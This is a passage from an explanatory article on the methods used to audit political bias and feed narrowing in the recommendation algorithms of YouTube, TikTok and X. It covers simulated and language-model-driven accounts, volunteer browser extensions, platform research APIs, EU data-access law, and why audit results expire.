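They also found that the choice of measure can reverse a result. Twitter's researchers had counted how many people saw at least one tweet from a party. With ranking in the simulation, 9.7% fewer far-left users saw any tweets from MPs of the far-left party LFI, but far-left users as a group saw 34.4% more of those MPs' tweets. An auditor who counted only people would have missed the narrowing of these users' feeds.

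### Accounts that take whatever they are offered

Some simulated accounts click on recommendations regardless of their content. YouTube audits that use such accounts have found that recommendations grow more partisan or conspiratorial, while studies of real viewing histories suggest that recommendations aren't the main route to extreme videos. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) suggest in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that these findings differ because real people turn down much of what a platform offers them.

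Their simulation has 600 users spread from left to right and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right videos appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. To choose recommendations for a user, the system finds the ten people with the most similar histories and scores each video by how many of them watched it, counting closer matches more:

score = Σ (similarity to person *k* × 1 if *k* watched the video, otherwise 0) ÷ Σ (similarity to person *k*)

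At each step it offers the user 20 videos.

In the first of two simulations, new users picked from the 20 at random. Among those who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. The far-right topic made up 75 of the 600 videos, or 12.5%, so these users began with roughly the share a random draw would give. Users who started elsewhere also saw more and more videos from both extremes, probably because a random chooser sometimes picks a niche video, and the system then matches that user with the small group who like such videos.

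In the second simulation, users chose videos by taste. Those who started in the centre were rarely offered extreme videos and rarely chose them. Wherever they started, users chose extreme videos no more often than they would have if they had picked by taste from the whole catalogue.

An audit whose accounts accept every recommendation therefore tends to overstate drift. This affects the later steps of Haroon and colleagues' audit, in which accounts followed 20 recommendations in a row, but it doesn't affect the homepages recorded before those steps. It may also affect the TikTok election audit. For six days, its accounts watched up to ten seconds of every video TikTok recommended, whereas a real Democrat might have swiped past an anti-Democratic video at once. If TikTok took that viewing as a sign of interest, a small initial skew could have grown.

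Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that one reasonable set of assumptions can produce the paradox, but not that YouTube works this way. They didn't test other settings. They also assume that the simulated users' tastes never change, which rules out the third position. They count a topic as amplified only if people consume more of it than their tastes call for. By that definition, a feed that gives a far-right viewer exactly the far-right videos he wants amplifies nothing, even if the feed is entirely one-sided.

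Researchers can make simulated accounts more like real users by giving them preferences. Hosseinmardi and colleagues took the preferences from real viewing histories, and Pecher and colleagues had their TikTok accounts skip videos that didn't match them.

### Accounts that follow only politics

People who follow politicians usually follow sports teams and relatives too. A simulated account that follows only one party's politicians and media starts with a feed that is already about as one-sided as it can get. If 95% of the political posts in its chronological feed come from its own side, ranking can raise that share by at most 5 points, whereas almost any stranger's post will lower it. An audit of such accounts will therefore tend to understate narrowing, and may report that ranking broadens feeds even when it would have narrowed an ordinary user's feed.

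In replies, by contrast, simulated accounts probably overstate how much ranking separates Democrats from Republicans. An and Joseph had their accounts follow the people most popular with those who reply to Trump. Someone who mostly follows friends and musicians would find fewer replies from followed accounts under a Trump post, so ranking those replies first would have less effect.

The auditors described in Towards Data Science copied the complete follow lists of real people, which deals with both problems. But this method gives auditors less control, because two real lists differ in much more than politics.

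### Accounts with no past

A new account has little engagement history for a ranking algorithm to learn from, so audits of new accounts are likely to understate any narrowing that comes from years of likes and replies. They may overstate a partisan tilt if the platform shows newcomers a default selection that later fades, as the results from Ye and colleagues' blank and balanced accounts suggest X did.

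How long an account stays "new" depends on the platform. On YouTube, far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos of centrist viewing, and on TikTok, political feeds became one-sided within about a day. X may be slower, and Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the platform may weigh profile details differently for established users. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* likewise says that its accounts captured only the earliest stage of a user's time on the platform. An auditor can partly check for this limitation by testing whether the result is still changing in the final week.

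### Location and browsing elsewhere

Location can distort a comparison if it differs between groups. In the TikTok election audit, the trained accounts were spread over three states, but the untrained ones were all set to Georgia. When the researchers compared trained with untrained accounts to measure narrowing, they were partly comparing states. Using only the Georgia accounts would remove the problem but would shrink the sample.

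Morosini and colleagues ran the best test of location itself, giving accounts with identical behaviour different apparent locations. Ranking added 1.6 percentage points less polarising content when the location was more urban, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for having tested 18 such effects. The direction of any error that location introduces into audits of X is therefore unknown.

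Browsing on other websites is harder to reproduce. Google collects data on visits to sites that use its services, and states in its privacy policy that it can use this data to personalise recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) describes a test of whether this tracking affects what YouTube shows people. Each account first watches one sports video, because YouTube showed the researchers no homepage recommendations until they had watched something. It then visits 20 news articles a day for five days and returns to the YouTube homepage after each day's reading. Four groups read outlets ranging from extreme left to extreme right, a fifth reads articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has tagged as misinformation, and a sixth reads nothing. The researchers run the experiment in Chrome, which allows tracking by default,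 and in Brave, which blocks it.

The study so far has results only for misinformation. With 100 accounts, YouTube's recommendations in the browser that allowed tracking became slightly more similar to a list of known false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. No such increase appeared in the private browser. Labelling the videos politically is still future work, so the study doesn't yet provide evidence about filter bubbles.

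Even the misinformation result is ambiguous. A video debunking a false claim resembles the claim about as closely as a video repeating it, and a homepage that moves from sport to any kind of news would probably score higher. A group that read only reliable news would help separate these explanations. Still, the difference between browsers suggests that YouTube responded to the visits. If it also responds to political reading, audits that start from a clean browser understate how much YouTube personalises for ordinary people.

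### Hidden experiments and lost accounts

Platforms test changes on random groups of users without telling them. Twitter's long-running experiment kept 1% of users on a chronological feed, so an auditor with six accounts had a 1 − 0.99⁶ = 6% chance of having at least one account without ranking. With 120 accounts the chance rises to 70%, but only about one account would be affected, so the audit is less likely to be misled. Companies run many tests at once, so the real chance of including a test account is higher, and the tests could skew the results in any direction. Running several identical accounts is the main protection against this, as it is against other kinds of noise.

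Losing accounts is a more visible problem. The TikTok election researchers attempted 567 runs and kept 323, a loss of 43%. Some phones lost their connection, and TikTok flagged some accounts as bots. In late July and August 2024, just after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the Texas accounts went offline and nobody on the team could fix them. After 11 November, TikTok began removing more automated accounts, which ended the study before the researchers could observe the period after the election.

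Random losses only make the results less precise. Losses bias the results if the platform removes accounts for behaviour related to what they were testing, or if one party's accounts survive mainly in one state. A rough bound for TikTok assumes that the lost runs were spread evenly between the parties and would all have shown no skew. The overall skew of about 0.2 would then fall to 0.2 × 323/567, or about 0.11, across all 567 runs, which still leans Republican.

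Morosini and colleagues lost about a quarter of their planned accounts on X. They found no sign that accounts with altered ages, genders or locations were lost at a different rate from the rest, which supports their tests of those details. Auditors studying politics need to check whether losses differ by party, and should compare accounts from the same place and week where they can.

### Letting a language model make the choices

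Language models can make simulated accounts less mechanical. In *AuditAgent*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that accounts with fixed rules behave unlike real users, and propose having a language model browse according to a set of preferences. Morosini and colleagues ran the most developed audit of this kind on a live platform. Their accounts, driven by GPT-4o, recorded more than 200,000 posts on X between 5 and 28 November 2024.

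Their measure of amplification is how much larger a type of content's share was in the ranked feed than in the same accounts' chronological feed:

| Type of post | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By authors with large followings | −11.0% | +38.4% |

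The −1.4% and −4.0% figures are indistinguishable from zero. The top row shows a partisan tilt, because ranking added right-leaning posts for both groups in similar proportion. The second row also shows narrowing, but only for right-leaning accounts. X's ranking therefore made conservatives' feeds more one-sided and liberals' feeds more mixed and much nastier.

The simulated accounts could like posts, follow authors and open replies, but they couldn't write replies. Angry replies from the left-leaning accounts therefore can't explain why those accounts saw 80% more toxic posts. X may have relied on other people's reactions, or counted opening replies as a sign of interest.

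Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment with real people provides a rough check on Morosini and colleagues' simulated accounts. Across all the simulated accounts, right-leaning posts rose from 14.9% of the chronological feed to about 18.4% of the ranked one. Among the volunteers, conservative content rose from 14.6% to 17.1%. The match is encouraging, but left-leaning posts made up only 6.5% of the simulated accounts' chronological feeds, compared with 32.0% of the volunteers'. The two teams labelled posts differently and worked more than a year apart, so some of the agreement and some of the disagreement may be accidental.

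The simulated accounts were also unusually active. The researchers instructed the model to act on at least one post in five, while the volunteers whose data Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used to build their simulation liked or retweeted about one tweet in 150. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because opening the replies counted as an action for the simulated accounts. This activity gives X plenty of data in a few weeks, which partly makes up for the accounts being new. But a model playing a conservative may be more consistently conservative than any real conservative, which would exaggerate narrowing.

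### Recording real people's feeds

A browser extension removes most of these problems because it records what a real person with a real history sees. Bouchaud and colleagues built one called Horus and used its volunteers for their 2023 audit of Twitter. By January 2024, people had installed it 2,258 times, and it had recorded 16.7 million tweets on the screens of 739 active users.

These studies rely on volunteers, who may not be typical users. Only 784 of the 4,965 people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, or 16%, had installed the extension at the start. In Milli and colleagues' sample, 77% leaned left. People who donate their data may also like and share more political posts than most users, which would give the algorithm more information for ranking their feeds. An extension also doesn't record what people see in the phone app, and researchers can't change a volunteer's follows or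 past clicks to test which of them affects the feed.

Simulated accounts and real people's feeds show fairly similar partisan tilts. On Twitter, Duskin and colleagues found a rightward shift with simulated accounts in November 2022, and Efstratiou and colleagues found one in real feeds three months later. The results agree less on narrowing. Bouchaud and colleagues found it among far-left volunteers who had years of likes on their accounts, but Duskin and colleagues found very little in their new accounts. To test whether past likes explain the difference, researchers could copy volunteers' follow lists into new accounts and compare those accounts' ranked feeds with the volunteers' own.

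### What platforms give researchers

Researchers approved by the platforms can also search public posts through research interfaces. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how complete these interfaces are. They recorded every post that Instagram's Explore feed showed one simulated account before the 2024 American election, and every post that TikTok's For You feed showed another before the 2025 German election. They then searched the companies' research interfaces for these posts, more than 4,000 in all.

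About 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts were available. The main reason Instagram posts were missing was a rule that limited full access to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Those thresholds would have excluded 11% and 2.5% of the same posts, so the 50% figure probably no longer describes Instagram.

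Deleted posts are a more lasting problem, especially for political research. When Bekavac and Mayer checked the TikTok posts again on 4 March 2025, 79% of the non-political posts were still online, but only 54% of the political ones were. Some of the missing posts had been viewed more than a million times. If one party's posts disappear faster than the other's, an auditor who collects the candidate pool a month late will misjudge which posts were available to rank.

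The interfaces also leave out much of the information attached to each post. For one Instagram post, the researchers counted 236 data fields sent to the user's browser and 100 in the research interface. The names of the missing fields suggest that some of them flag posts whose spread Instagram had limited, which would be especially useful for auditing ranking.

Even a complete interface of this kind would show the posts on a platform, but not the feed any one person saw. It would be most useful for measuring supply, such as how many Republican and Democratic videos were on TikTok in 2024.

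### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. Under Article 40(12), the largest platforms must let researchers use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks, including risks to elections. The Act doesn't define "publicly accessible", so platforms have largely decided for themselves what to include. Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public. Researchers apply for it through a national regulator, which vets them under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. They would probably have to apply this way to get records of which posts appeared on whose screens, like those Twitter's own researchers used in 2020.

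Researchers using Article 40(12) have mostly obtained the partial access that Bekavac and Mayer measured. Applicants have reported unexplained refusals and waits of weeks or months, and some platforms ask to see drafts before publication. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week. The European Commission has fined X €120 million, in part for failing to give researchers enough access, and has preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok broke the same rule. Platforms have also rejected projects because they didn't deal exclusively with risks inside the EU, which makes it harder to study how feeds treat Democrats and Republicans.

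### Why results expire

An accurate audit can be out of date by the time people read it. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X in 2023 and published it in 2026. Morosini and colleagues collected feeds in November 2024, and their paper is dated July 2026. By then, X had replaced the ranking system both teams had studied.

X's published code makes it possible to follow some of the changes. The release of May 2026 added new ways of finding candidate posts and a version of the system that outsiders can run, according to X. The weights have kept moving since. The commentator Peter Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the penalty X applies when it predicts that someone will mark a post "not interested":

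| Date in 2026 | Weight on "not interested" | Likes needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | 61 |
| End of September | −47.5 | 67 |
| Middle of October | −52.3 | 74 |
| Start of November | −53.1 | 75 |
| Start of December | −55.7 | 79 |

A like has a weight of 0.708. If a post has a 30% chance of a like and a 0.4% chance of a "not interested", its score from those two reactions alone is 0.212 − 0.173 = +0.04 with August's penalty and 0.212 − 0.223 = −0.01 with December's. The same user, with the same follows and habits, becomes less likely to see it. If people mostly use the "not interested" button on the other side's posts, these changes will have narrowed feeds a little, but nobody has measured whether people use it that way.

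However, reading the code can't replace an audit. X had begun labelling posts that solicit replies, but Mick couldn't confirm that it had started to penalise them, because one switch wasn't in the public code. The code also contains an inactive rule that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they attract more than seven reposts per 100 likes. Switching it on could quickly remove much of the politics from people's feeds. Morosini and colleagues add that outsiders can't verify code without the trained model and live data, and that a bias can result from what a system optimises even if no line of code specifies it.

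Some changes affect the division between users and platform directly. When X began boosting posts from mutuals in July 2026, it said that data on mutual follows had been missing from its ranking. According to MediaPost's *X* (2026), the fault may have helped to fill the main feed with posts from outside people's networks. The blogger thezvi, in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, reported that followed accounts had supplied 27% of the first 300 items in one For You feed before the fix and 37% after it. That is a single account, but it illustrates the problem. Suppose the gap between a Democrat's and a Republican's feed is 80 points among posts from followed accounts and 10 points among strangers' posts:

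before: 0.27 × 80 + 0.73 × 10 = 28.9 points

after: 0.37 × 80 + 0.63 × 10 = 35.9 points

The total gap grows by 7 points, and the share that comes through followed accounts rises from 75% to 82%, although neither user has changed their behavior. An auditor working in June would have attributed less of the gap to users' follows than one working in August.

Faults like this are not unusual. LatestLY's *X 'For You' Algorithm Affected by 'Significant Bug'* reports another, which Elon Musk said had caused people to see fewer posts from accounts they followed. An audit during such a fault would measure people's feeds correctly, but auditors could easily mistake the bug for a policy.

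A change in ranking can also make an audit method less reliable. In October 2026, Musk said that X was developing models to predict how long people look at a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). The effect on feeds is still uncertain, but the change matters for audits that use accounts driven by language models. In Morosini and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o had to process every post, even those it then ignored, so the time a post stayed on screen depended on computing speed rather than interest. That may have mattered little in 2024. On a platform that ranks by reading time, the same accounts could appear most interested in the posts that took longest to process. An auditor would have to set their reading times deliberately, preferably from records of how long real people spend on posts they like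 and posts they skip.
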